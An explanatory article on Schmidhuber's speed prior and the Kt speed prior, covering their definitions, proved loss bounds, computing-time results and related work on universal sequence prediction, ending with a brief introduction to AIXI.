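# Loss Bounds and Computing Time of Schmidhuber's Speed Prior

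## What a speed prior is and why one was proposed

A speed prior is a probability distribution over strings of data that gives little weight to strings that take a long time to compute. The idea comes from inductive inference, the study of how to predict the continuation of a sequence without knowing what produces it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, introduced the first speed prior in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He meant it as a computable substitute for Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which predicts extremely well in theory but cannot be computed. It was largely unknown how well Schmidhuber's prior predicts and how long it takes to compute until Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved the first general results in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, which also added a second speed prior.

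### Programs as hypotheses

In sequence prediction, bits arrive one at a time from an unknown source, and before each bit the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. If the predictor starts with a list of candidate sources and a weight for each, it can easily do this with Bayes' rule. After each bit, it raises the weights of the sources under which that bit was likely and lowers the others. Choosing the list is harder. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed using every computer program as a hypothesis.

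The programs run on a monotone machine. This is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with an input tape that it reads in one direction only, an output tape that it writes in one direction only, and some work tapes for its calculations. It cannot take back a bit once it has printed it. A program p computes a string x if the machine prints x after reading all of p and nothing beyond it. Some monotone machines are universal: given a code for any other monotone machine, they imitate it. The theory fixes one universal machine and asks what happens when its input comes from a fair coin. The coin spells out a given program of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), so the probability that the output begins with x is

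M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that compute x.

This is the Solomonoff prior, M. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a high M because a very short program prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself, so its M is close to 2^(−1,000,000). The predicted probability that 1 comes next after a string x is M(x1)/M(x).

Strictly speaking, M is a semimeasure. In an ordinary probability distribution, M(x0) and M(x1) would add up to M(x), but here they can add up to less because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. The definition of a semimeasure requires only that the empty string have a value of at most 1 and that the value of each string x be at least the sum of the values of x0 and x1. Both speed priors are also semimeasures.

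M predicts well because it dominates every computable distribution. For each computable distribution μ, there is a positive constant c such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every sequence x. Because c depends only on μ, the probability M assigns to a sequence is smaller than μ's by at most a fixed factor, however long the sequence is. Solomonoff showed that if μ is the true source, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

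### Why no one can compute M

One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The total approaches M(x), but we can never tell when it is close enough to stop. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one, and no general method can determine which programs will never print anything.

A cleverer algorithm would not remove this obstacle, which the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never converges on it. So a predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences cannot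 be computable. M is not computable, but one can approximate M(x) from below. A prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the ratio cannot be approximated from below in the same way. Its approximations eventually converge, but a later one may be further off than an earlier one.

Interest in Solomonoff induction has revived, mostly among researchers who want to explain why deep neural networks generalise. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connected it to mainstream statistics by showing that the sum defining M, suitably rearranged, contains approximations to the Bayesian evidence of any computable statistical model. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory offers much guidance. M depends on the choice of universal machine, and two choices can give the same string probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. M succeeds because of dominance,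 and he does not see what the preference for short programs adds. Any computable approximation to M also loses the universality that made M attractive. He advises accepting that every usable method has a restrictive bias and choosing that bias carefully. A speed prior fits this advice fairly well because its bias is explicit, but it also depends on the choice of machine.

The obvious fix is to cap the programs' running time, but the resulting probabilities can still be hard to compute. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), being able to compute the probabilities of time-bounded universal distributions efficiently is roughly equivalent to the nonexistence of one-way functions, the easy-to-compute but hard-to-invert functions on which cryptography relies. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient sequence prediction is possible if one can feasibly estimate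 the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. Schmidhuber's approach sets no cap on running time and instead gives slow programs less weight in the sum.

### Data from a machine with limited resources

M also assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, as long as a short program eventually outputs them. Schmidhuber objects to this as well as to M's incomputability. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he says it does not match our intuitive notion of simplicity.

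Solomonoff assumed only that the probabilities are computable, so the bits themselves could be random. Schmidhuber's alternative, in *The New AI* (2003), makes the stronger assumption that a machine computes the data deterministically. Such a machine plausibly has limited resources, and some outputs take far more resources to compute than others. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

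The claim that data are rarer when they take longer to compute does little to justify 1/t in particular. The Serious Science lecture appeals to ordinary experience: most of the data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours and very few took days. This supports a probability that falls as computing time t increases, but 1/t² and 1/√t fall too. The advantage of 1/t is that doubling the time halves the probability, which is easy to reproduce by flipping a coin.

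Schmidhuber applies the assumption literally to the whole physical world. He predicts from it that the apparent randomness of radioactive decay comes from a fast pseudorandom generator (a program whose output only looks random), and that large-scale quantum computation will not work well. One can use the prior without believing any of this, but noisy data fall outside the assumption that motivates it, and the proofs about its prediction errors do not cover such data.

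### GUESS and FAST

Schmidhuber had already turned the idea into an algorithm in 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He called it GUESS, and it needs only a universal monotone machine and a fair coin:

1. Toss the coin until it lands heads. If that took i tosses, set a time allowance of 2^i steps.
2. Start the machine. Each time it asks for another bit of input, toss the coin to supply the bit and cut the allowance in half.
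3. Stop once the number of steps so far exceeds the allowance.

The speed prior of x is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, picture a monkey at a keyboard. For M, the monkey types a program; for the speed prior, it must type a time limit first.

The halving in step 2 divides the remaining time equally between the two ways the program could continue. It also means that a program's length lowers its probability twice. The coin produces a particular program of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), and by the time the machine has read them all, the allowance has shrunk by a factor of 2^|p|. If the program needs t steps, the original allowance must have been at least about 2^|p| × t, and the chance of drawing one that large is about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two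 probabilities gives 2^(−2|p|)/t.

GUESS runs one random program, while its deterministic counterpart, FAST, runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST gives every program p of at most i bits 2^(i−|p|) steps, and then it starts again with phase i+1. For example, in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each new phase doubles the number of steps for every program from the previous phase and adds the programs that are one bit longer. FAST modifies a search method due to Leonid Levin. Schmidhuber regards it as the most efficient way of computing everything, because it produces each string as quickly as that string's fastest program would, up to a constant factor.

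### Two speed priors

A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i exactly when t ≤ 2^(i−|p|), or, taking logarithms to base 2, when

|p| + log t ≤ i.

The left-hand side is the program's Kt cost. The smallest Kt cost of any program for x is the Kt complexity of x, a notion also due to Levin. Adding one bit to a program's length raises its Kt cost by as much as doubling its running time.

Schmidhuber's speed prior, S_Fast, weights each phase by 2^(−i) and each program within it by 2^(−|p|):

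S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|), summed over all phases i and all programs p that compute x in phase i.

The Kt speed prior, S_Kt, which Filan and colleagues introduced, leaves out the phases and penalises Kt cost directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t, summed over all programs p that compute x, where t is the running time of p.

Filan and colleagues convert the first formula into the form of the second, up to a constant factor, in two steps. A program that finishes in phase i also finishes in every later phase. The weights 2^(−i), 2^(−i−1) and so on add up to twice the first, so counting each program only in the first phase where it finishes halves the sum. The number of that phase is the program's Kt value, |p| + log₂ t, rounded up to a whole number, so 2^(−i) lies between half of 2^(−|p|)/t and 2^(−|p|)/t itself. Multiplying by the remaining 2^(−|p|) shows that S_Fast(x) lies between the sum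 of 2^(−2|p|)/t and twice that sum. The coin tosses of GUESS led to the same expression. Length reduces a program's weight in S_Fast twice, first through the phase number, since long programs get less time in each phase, and again through the explicit factor 2^(−|p|), whereas S_Kt has only the first of these reductions.

To justify calling S_Kt a speed prior, Filan and colleagues prove that it has two properties that Schmidhuber had established for S_Fast. They know of no other distributions with both.

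The first is the 1/t bound. If no program computes x within t steps, every term in the sum for x is smaller than 2^(−|p|)/t. The total over all such strings counts only those that don't extend another such string. No program in this total is then the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality their weights 2^(−|p|) sum to at most 1, and the total is at most 1/t.

The strength of this bound depends on which computation is timed. Filan and colleagues time the fastest single program for x. Because a program can always contain x verbatim and copy it out quickly, only very long strings are slow by this measure. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber instead times FAST as a whole, which needs on the order of 2^n steps to reach a typical string of n random bits. S_Fast satisfies this stricter postulate, since the strings that first appear after phase k have a total probability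 of at most 2^(−k). S_Kt does not, because it gives each of the 2^n strings of n bits a probability of at least 2^(−n) divided by some fixed power of n. Their total probability therefore shrinks only like an inverse power of n, while the stricter postulate would require something close to 2^(−n). This slow decay also makes S_Kt much harder to compute than S_Fast.

The second property concerns infinite sequences. Suppose some program q prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, and let g(n) be any function that grows faster than f(n). By the Kraft inequality again, programs that need at least g(n) steps together contribute at most 1/g(n) to S_Kt, while q contributes at least 2^(−|q|)/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to that of the fast ones is therefore at most 2^|q| · f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero as n grows. M lacks this property because a program's weight under M does not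 depend on its running time, so a slow program keeps its share as n grows.

This result holds in the limit, and the sequence may have to be very long before the bound is useful. If q has 100 bits and prints one symbol per step, while competing programs need n² steps to print n symbols, the bound on the ratio is 2^100/n. This guarantees nothing until the sequence is longer than about 10^30 symbols.

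A calculation by Herrmann and Schmidhuber shows what one gives up by discounting slow programs. They consider a string that has resisted further compression for a while and estimate the chance that more computing time will yield a shorter description. Under M, this chance falls exponentially the longer the search has stalled, while under the speed prior it is approximately zero from the start. They add that their time scale, which grows faster than any computable function, exaggerates the contrast, and that the drop is milder at realistic running times.

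### An example with two programs

Suppose two programs print the same string. Program A is 20 bits long and runs for 2^30 (about a billion) steps. Program B is 40 bits long and runs for 2^6 (64) steps.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−20) | 2^(−40) | A ahead by 2^20 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−50) | 2^(−46) | B ahead by 2^4 |
| S_Fast, up to a constant factor | 2^(−70) | 2^(−86) | A ahead by 2^16 |

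M ignores running time, so it gives A more weight because A is shorter. S_Kt takes both length and running time into account. B is 20 bits longer than A but 2^24 (about 17 million) times faster, so S_Kt gives B 16 times as much weight as A. S_Fast counts the 20 extra bits twice, and the resulting 40-bit penalty outweighs B's speed, so A gets about 65,000 times as much weight as B.

So S_Fast favours short programs more than S_Kt does, despite its name. A program one bit longer must run twice as fast to keep the same weight under S_Kt, and four times as fast under S_Fast. To get more weight than A, a 40-bit program would have to be more than 2^20 times faster than A under S_Kt and more than 2^40 times faster under S_Fast, which is impossible because A takes only 2^30 steps.

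## What has been proved about prediction errors

A speed prior trades some of M's dominance for computability. Filan and colleagues worked out how many extra prediction errors result. For S_Kt, the number is small whenever the source's probabilities are quick to estimate. For S_Fast, they could prove the same only for deterministic sequences.

### Loss and relative entropy

A loss function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a prediction and an outcome. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the total loss is the number of errors. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives a less symmetrical example, in which carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.3 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 on a sunny day and 1 on a rainy one.

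Any distribution over sequences yields a predictor. Before each symbol, the predictor computes the expected loss of each option under that distribution and picks the option with the smallest. Under 0-1 loss, it guesses the more likely symbol. In the weather example, it takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. The informed predictor uses the true source μ as its distribution, and no other predictor has a lower expected loss. The theorems bound the extra loss over the first n symbols from using a speed prior instead of μ. They assume that predictions do not affect the data, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

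The bounds depend on the relative entropy between the source and the prior S:

D_n = the expected value, under μ, of ln( μ(x) / S(x) ), where x is the first n symbols.

If S gives every string at least 1/K of the probability that μ gives it, D_n is at most ln K. Hutter's general loss bound turns D_n into a limit on losses. If L is the informed predictor's expected loss over the first n symbols, then

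extra loss ≤ D_n + √(4·L·D_n + D_n²) ≤ 2·D_n + 2·√(L·D_n).

To prove this, Hutter compares the two predictors one symbol at a time. Suppose the next symbol is certain to be 1, but S gives it a probability of only 49%. The predictor using S guesses 0 and loses 1, and this step adds ln(1/0.49), or about 0.71, to the relative entropy. Now suppose the true probability of a 1 is 51%, and S still gives it 49%. Guessing 0 instead of 1 raises the expected loss by only 0.02, but the step adds just 0.0008 to the relative entropy. Near-ties like this can add up to a large extra loss while D_n stays small. They arise only where the informed predictor also does badly, which is why L appears in the bound. Hutter shows that, for any positive A, the predictor's expected loss at each step is at most (1 + A) times the informed predictor's loss plus (1 + A/4 + 1/A) times that step's relative entropy. Summing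 over the steps and choosing the best A gives the bound.

### The bound for the Kt speed prior

The main theorem of Filan and colleagues covers every source that is estimable in polynomial time. In the form used in the proof, this means that a polynomial-time program computes a semimeasure ν that is at least some constant fraction of the source's distribution μ on every string. If ν did not have to be a semimeasure, every source would qualify, because ν could equal 1 on every string. Examples of sources the theorem covers include a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, such as the binary digits of √2.

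For such a source, the extra loss of S_Kt is at most 2·D_n + 2·√(L·D_n), and D_n grows no faster than log n. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol goes to zero.

The proof has to show that S_Kt(x) is never far below μ(x). Because S_Kt(x) is a sum over programs, it is enough to find one short and reasonably fast program for each string x. Filan and colleagues find these programs by building a machine that turns random bits into samples from ν.

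The machine treats its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the possible outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose ν assigns probability 3/4 to a first symbol of 0 and 1/4 to a first symbol of 1. Numbers below 3/4 then stand for 0, and the rest stand for 1. If the first input bit is 0, the number is below 1/2, so the machine prints 0. If the bit is 1, the number could be on either side of 3/4, so the machine reads another bit and prints 0 if the input is 10 and 1 if it is 11. With coin tosses as input, it prints 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which matches ν. It then subdivides the chosen part of the range in the same way for each later symbol. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, decodes files this way.

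Each string x thus has its own interval of width ν(x). Every interval contains a smaller one that is at least a quarter as wide and consists of all the inputs that begin with some finite string of bits. For the interval of x, this finite string is a program p of at most log₂(1/ν(x)) + 2 bits that makes the machine print x.

This program is also fast. To print n symbols, the machine evaluates ν 2n times, and each evaluation takes polynomial time. It also has to read p, but p cannot be very long. A polynomial-time program writes ν(x) as a fraction, and it has time to write only polynomially many digits, so log₂(1/ν(x)) is at most polynomial in n. The universal machine can imitate this machine with a polynomial slowdown, given a code of fixed length. The sum for S_Kt(x) therefore includes a term that gives

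S_Kt(x) ≥ c · μ(x) / g(n),

where g is a polynomial and the constant c does not depend on x. It follows that D_n is at most ln g(n) + ln(1/c), which grows like log n. Hutter stated his loss bound for weighted averages of distributions, but it holds for any prior, so inserting this D_n completes the proof.

M satisfies the same inequality with a constant in place of g(n). The polynomial comes from dividing each program's weight by its running time. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so the probabilities S_Kt gives to all strings of n symbols add up to at most 1/n. D_n is therefore at least ln n for every source, and no proof can remove this growth. But some of that relative entropy comes from the missing probability, which need not affect whether S_Kt predicts 0 or 1. A different argument might still improve the loss bound, and Filan and colleagues leave open whether one can.

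### What the bound allows

Suppose that D_n is 3 ln n, which is about 41 for a sequence of a million symbols. Under 0-1 loss, the theorem then allows the following numbers of extra errors:

| Symbols | Errors of the informed predictor | Extra errors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 (deterministic source) | 83 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 (deterministic source) | 124 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 4,150 |
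| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | about 158,000 |

On a deterministic source, a sequence a thousand times as long leads to at most 41 more errors. On the noisy source, the number of extra errors grows with the length of the sequence, but it falls as a share of the informed predictor's errors, from about 4% to less than 0.2%. The bound can also be much too high. For a million fair coin flips, it allows about 9,200 extra errors, although every predictor has the same expected number of errors, exactly 500,000.

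The 3 in this illustration is an assumption. The theorem shows only that D_n is at most some multiple of ln n for large n, and the multiple is larger for sources whose probabilities take longer to compute. A longer description of the source also raises the bound. If the code for the decoding machine has 1,000 bits, it adds 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, to the bound on D_n. This alone allows 1,386 more errors on a deterministic source, far more than the 83 in the table.

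This dependence is unavoidable for any predictor. For every predictor, there is a string of a million symbols on which all of its guesses are wrong. If that string is followed by zeros forever, a program can still print the whole sequence quickly, because the program can contain the million symbols. So the theorem describes how errors accumulate for a fixed source, but it gives no limit on the errors in the first million symbols that holds for all sources.

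### Schmidhuber's prior and random sources

On deterministic sequences, S_Fast does almost as well as S_Kt. Under 0-1 loss, a predictor makes an error only if it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half. Each error therefore at least halves the prior probability of the sequence so far, and the number of errors is at most log₂(1/S(x)). If a program p prints x in t steps, log₂(1/S(x)) is at most |p| + log₂ t for S_Kt, which is the quantity that Kt complexity minimizes over programs, and at most 2|p| + log₂ t for S_Fast. For example, if a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n symbols, S_Kt makes at most about 140 errors in the first million symbols and S_Fast at most about 240.

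Filan and colleagues use Hutter's bound to prove the general version. If a program prints the sequence in polynomial time and correct predictions have zero loss, the loss of S_Fast grows at most logarithmically. This result is in the longer version of their paper. In the abstract of the conference version, the predictive properties of S_Fast are still an open question.

When the source is random, the proof for S_Kt no longer works for S_Fast. The decoding machine's program for x has to specify which of the many possible outcomes occurred, and this takes about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits. Its factor 2^(−|p|) is therefore about μ(x), which is what the proof needs. S_Fast charges for length twice, so the factor becomes μ(x)², and the bound weakens to

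S_Fast(x) ≥ c · μ(x)² / g(n).

The extra factor of μ(x) adds the source's entropy, the expected value of ln(1/μ(x)), to the bound on D_n. A deterministic source has no entropy, so its bound stays the same. For fair coin flips the entropy is n ln 2, or about 693,000 for a million flips. Hutter's bound then allows more than a million extra errors in a million guesses, so it doesn't limit the number of errors at all.

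A useless bound does not show that the predictor is bad. On fair coin flips, S_Fast cannot do worse than any other predictor. But a rough calculation suggests how it could fail on other sequences. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, independently, and that S_Fast(x) is roughly proportional to μ(x)². Rain and sun then get weights of 0.3² and 0.7², so S_Fast gives rain a probability of about 16%. Under 0-1 loss this error does no harm, because 16% and 30% are both below one half. In Hutter's weather example, though, the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. At 16%, the predictor chooses sunglasses every day, with an expected loss of 0.30 instead of the umbrella's 0.24. The extra loss of 0.06 a day would never shrink. This is not a proof, because the factors that the calculation ignores could change individual predictions.

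Schmidhuber's *The New AI* gives an earlier guarantee that allows some randomness. It covers data from a process like GUESS that runs on a different machine or wastes some of its time. S_Fast dominates the distribution of such data up to a constant factor, so D_n stays below a constant and Hutter's bound applies. But the guarantee assumes that the data come from a prior much like S_Fast, and such a prior rarely produces long sequences. A million symbols take at least a million steps to print, and the prior assigns a total probability of around one in a million to all outputs that take that long. An ordinary biased coin doesn't fit this assumption, because it can go on producing symbols forever.

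Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for random sources does not extend to S_Fast, because its bound on relative entropy is weaker, but they offer neither a proof nor a counterexample. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also reports that S_Kt's predictions approach the true probabilities, in an averaged sense, for every source estimable in polynomial time, and that nothing comparable was known for S_Fast on random sources. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an answer.

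### Comparison with M

M has a stronger guarantee. Because of M's dominance, D_n never exceeds a constant for any computable source, however long the sequence. Hutter shows that D_n also bounds the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, so for M this sum stays finite even over an infinite sequence, which is Solomonoff's original theorem. Milovanov (2020) points out in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* that the theorem's proof uses no property of M except dominance. For S_Kt, the corresponding bound on the sum grows like log n, so the average squared error per symbol still goes to zero.

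If a self-delimiting description of k bits determines the whole sequence, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong symbols add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, according to Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For k = 100, the first term is about 69. This bound does not depend on the program's running time, whereas the guarantee for S_Kt is weaker for slower programs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also show that M does less well when only some positions in the sequence follow a computable pattern. The total error at those positions can be infinite, although the sum of the squared errors remains finite.

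M may learn slowly even though its total error is finite. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* gives a rule of thumb that, for a random source with a description of s bits, Solomonoff's method predicts most of the sequence to within an error of ε once the number of observations is well above s/ε². For a source of 1,000 bits and an error of 0.1, this means well over 100,000 observations. For sequences this long, the log n term in S_Kt's bound may matter less than the length of the source's description, which affects the bounds for both predictors.

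The result is similar under logarithmic loss, where a predictor that gave probability q to the symbol that occurred has loss −log q. Hutter's bound does not cover this loss, which has no upper limit, but the calculation is easier. The extra loss of S relative to μ on a sequence x is exactly log(μ(x)/S(x)). As Sterkenburg explains, the loss of a weighted average of predictors therefore exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a constant on any sequence. By the inequality from the proof above, S_Kt's extra loss relative to a source estimable in polynomial time is at most a multiple of log n on every sequence, not just on average.

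### Predictors with a fixed limit

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk took the approach of limiting in advance how complicated a source may be. Filan and colleagues compare his predictor with their own. Vovk fixes a polynomial time limit and a limit on program length that grows like log n. A source qualifies if a program can compute the probability of every string of n symbols within the time limit while reading no more of its own code than the length limit allows. For each pair of limits, Vovk constructs a predictor that works for all qualifying sources and runs in polynomial time.

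A drawback of Vovk's predictor is that the user has to choose its limits. With a time limit of n³, for example, the guarantee does not cover sources that need n⁴ steps, and any higher polynomial limit still leaves out some polynomial-time sources. The guarantee for S_Kt covers every polynomial, so Filan and colleagues consider it the more general method. But Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, so it may be better for a user who has a good idea of how complex the source is.

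*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) also starts from a fixed class. It constructs a single computable predictor that competes with all primitive-recursive ones, which need only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. This class includes every polynomial-time predictor and many slower ones. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives up generality for speed. It presents polynomial-time algorithms with provable limits on their mistakes for highly repetitive deterministic sequences. One of its measures of complexity is the size of the smallest set of rules that builds the sequence by joining shorter pieces. A sequence with a short program but little repetition, such as the digits of √2, can be complex by this measure, even though both speed priors learn it with only logarithmically many errors.

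## What has been proved about computing time, and agents built on speed priors

Filan and colleagues gave algorithms that approximate S_Fast in exponential time and S_Kt in doubly exponential time, to any desired accuracy. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for either prior.

### Running FAST until little is left

The algorithm runs FAST phase by phase and adds up the weights of all programs that print x. Programs that finish later can still raise the total, as with M, but a speed prior limits how much they can add, which M does not. The algorithm stops once this limit is at most a chosen fraction ε of the total so far. With ε = 0.1, the result is within 10% of the true value.

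For S_Fast, phase i has the weight 2^(−i), so everything after phase k adds at most 2^(−k). Each further phase halves the uncertainty.

For S_Kt, the limit falls much more slowly, and halving the uncertainty takes twice as many phases instead of one more. A program still unfinished after phase k has a Kt cost above k. If it has fewer than k − log₂ k bits, it must run for more than k steps. If it has more bits than that, it needs at least k − log₂ k steps to read them. Either way, its weight is at most 2^(−|p|) divided by k − log₂ k, so by the Kraft inequality all unfinished programs together add at most 1/(k − log₂ k). From phase 7 on, this is less than 2/(k+1), the limit that Filan and colleagues give. Their proof covers only programs longer than k bits or slower than 2^k steps. It omits those that exceed k only when length and log-time are added, but the limit is still correct.

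The number of phases also depends on how small the prior's value can be. A program can contain an n-bit string verbatim, so S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n) and S_Kt(x) at least about 2^(−n), ignoring polynomial factors. The first k phases take 2^(k+1)·(k − 1) + 2 steps in total. For a string of 10 bits and an accuracy of 10%, this gives:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prior, at least | 2^(−20) | 2^(−10) |
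| Still missing after k phases, at most | 2^(−k) | 2/(k+1) |
| Phases needed | 24 | 20,480 |
| Steps needed | about 770 million | about 2^20,495 |

An ordinary computer manages the first number of steps in seconds. The second number has more than 6,000 digits.

That number comes from trying every program, which random sampling avoids. Suppose the universal machine runs on coin tosses, and let t be the step at which it finishes printing x. Then S_Kt(x) is the average of 1/t, counting runs that never print x as zero. In the example, about 100,000 random runs of at most 20,480 steps each, or about two billion steps in all, would usually give an estimate within 10%. In general, sampling takes on the order of 1/(ε³ · S_Kt(x)²) steps, which is exponential in n but not doubly exponential. The large gap between the two priors therefore applies to deterministic algorithms, the only kind Filan and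 colleagues analyse. They leave open how far their upper bounds can be lowered.

### Why no polynomial-time algorithm exists

The proof adapts Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors. Suppose a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm approximated one of the speed priors to within 10%. Then we could build a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the next symbol to which the algorithm assigns the lower probability. By the loss bounds, a predictor that uses the approximation should make only logarithmically many errors on this sequence. But it gets every symbol wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

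Most claims that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. This proof needs no such conjecture because it constructs the difficult sequence from the supposed algorithm.

The theorems, as stated, rule out an approximation for every ε > 0, which is slightly too strong. At ε = 1, any output from zero to twice the true value is accurate enough, so an algorithm that always outputs zero qualifies. The published proof for S_Kt works for ε below 1, and the one for S_Fast only for ε below 1/2.

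A direct calculation covers both priors for every ε below 1. If the approximation assigns a symbol no more probability than its alternative, the prior assigns that symbol a probability of at most (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 55%, so the prior probability of the first 1,000 symbols in a sequence of such symbols is at most 0.55^1000, or about 10^(−260), and it keeps shrinking exponentially as the sequence grows. But both speed priors assign any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time a probability that shrinks only polynomially.

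### Sequences that are easy to compute

The lower bound is for the worst case. The algorithm for S_Fast can stop much earlier on a sequence that some program q prints in polynomial time. If q takes f(n) steps to print the first n symbols, S_Fast gives those symbols a probability of at least about 2^(−2|q|)/f(n). The number of phases then grows only like log n, and the number of steps is polynomial in n.

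To make a prediction, the algorithm must also evaluate the continuation that does not occur, which q never prints. Filan and colleagues show that its probability cannot be too small either. A slightly longer program can use q to print the first n symbols and then print the other symbol. This program must contain the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. These bits count twice in S_Fast, so the probability falls by a factor of n⁴, and the computing time remains polynomial.

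For S_Kt, the factor is only n², but the number of phases is polynomial in n, so the number of steps is exponential. Filan and colleagues conclude that S_Kt is not efficiently computable even on the sequences it predicts well. Sampling weakens this conclusion too, because S_Kt(x) is at least 1 divided by a polynomial on these sequences, so polynomially many random steps are enough.

These results are consistent with the lower bound, because the difficult sequence takes more than polynomial time to compute when it is built from a real approximation of S_Fast.

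The polynomial bound on computing time also includes a factor of about 2^(2|q|), which is constant only because q stays the same as the sequence grows. For a program of 100 bits, this factor is 2^200, or about 10^60. In practice, the algorithm still has to find q by brute force.

### The difficulty of finding short, fast programs

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can replace brute force in general. *The program is still there* (2026) considers strings of ℓ² bits that a program of about ℓ bits prints quickly. Under the same assumption, for some of these strings, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. For example, a string of a million bits would have a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but the algorithm would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits. If P = NP, however, a polynomial-time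 algorithm finds a shortest fast program.

A related problem is to compute only a string's Kt complexity, without finding the program. This number gives the largest term in the sum for S_Kt, which is 2 to the power of minus the Kt complexity. No polynomial-time algorithm approximates the sum, but nobody has proved that none computes its largest term. In October 2026, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues still called this a longstanding open problem in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*. The proof for the sum uses the fact that the values for x0 and x1 add up to at most the value for x, so choosing the less likely symbol at least halves the probability. No comparable rule is known that would force the Kt complexity up at every step.

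More is known about variants of Kt complexity. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, survey versions in which a program may toss coins and must print the string with probability at least 2/3. For some of these, even a randomised algorithm cannot estimate the complexity in polynomial time, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. Goldberg and colleagues let programs make guesses, as long as every run prints either the string or a failure symbol and at least one prints the string. They prove that deciding whether this complexity is below a given number takes exponential time, even for algorithms that may guess proofs of both positive and negative answers. Neither result settles the question for ordinary Kt complexity.

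### Prediction with a fixed time limit

Recent work on universal prediction mostly fixes a time limit instead of discounting slow programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains how to make such predictions efficiently if one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit.

The time needed to condition on the past can grow exponentially with the difference in length between the shortest fast description of the past and its shortest description of any kind. The predictor therefore divides the past into blocks. It gives the candidate programs the completed blocks as input and conditions only on the current block, for which the difference is small on average.

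The method needs far more data than Solomonoff induction. For a binary source with a 1,000-bit description and an error of at most 0.1 at 90% of positions, the proved bound requires about 10^14 observations, compared with 10^6 when there is no time limit, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Closing this gap is an open problem. The assumption is also strong. It implies that one-way functions do not exist, so anyone who believes that modern cryptography is secure should expect the assumption to be false.

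*Learning with Simulators* avoids this assumption by solving an easier problem. Data points arrive from an unknown process that a program can simulate within a known polynomial time limit. The learner predicts only a label for each point, not the point itself, and a fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. Whole sequences can easily be sampled from a time-bounded universal distribution by picking a random program and running it until the limit. Using such samples, a single algorithm learns the labels for every process of this kind, and its share of errors goes to zero. The algorithm needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with any given set of labelled examples, and its running time grows exponentially with the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how varied the rules are.

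### AIXI with a speed prior

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, receives an observation and a reward after each action. It treats every program q as a possible environment with weight 2^(−|q|) and drops the programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason as M.

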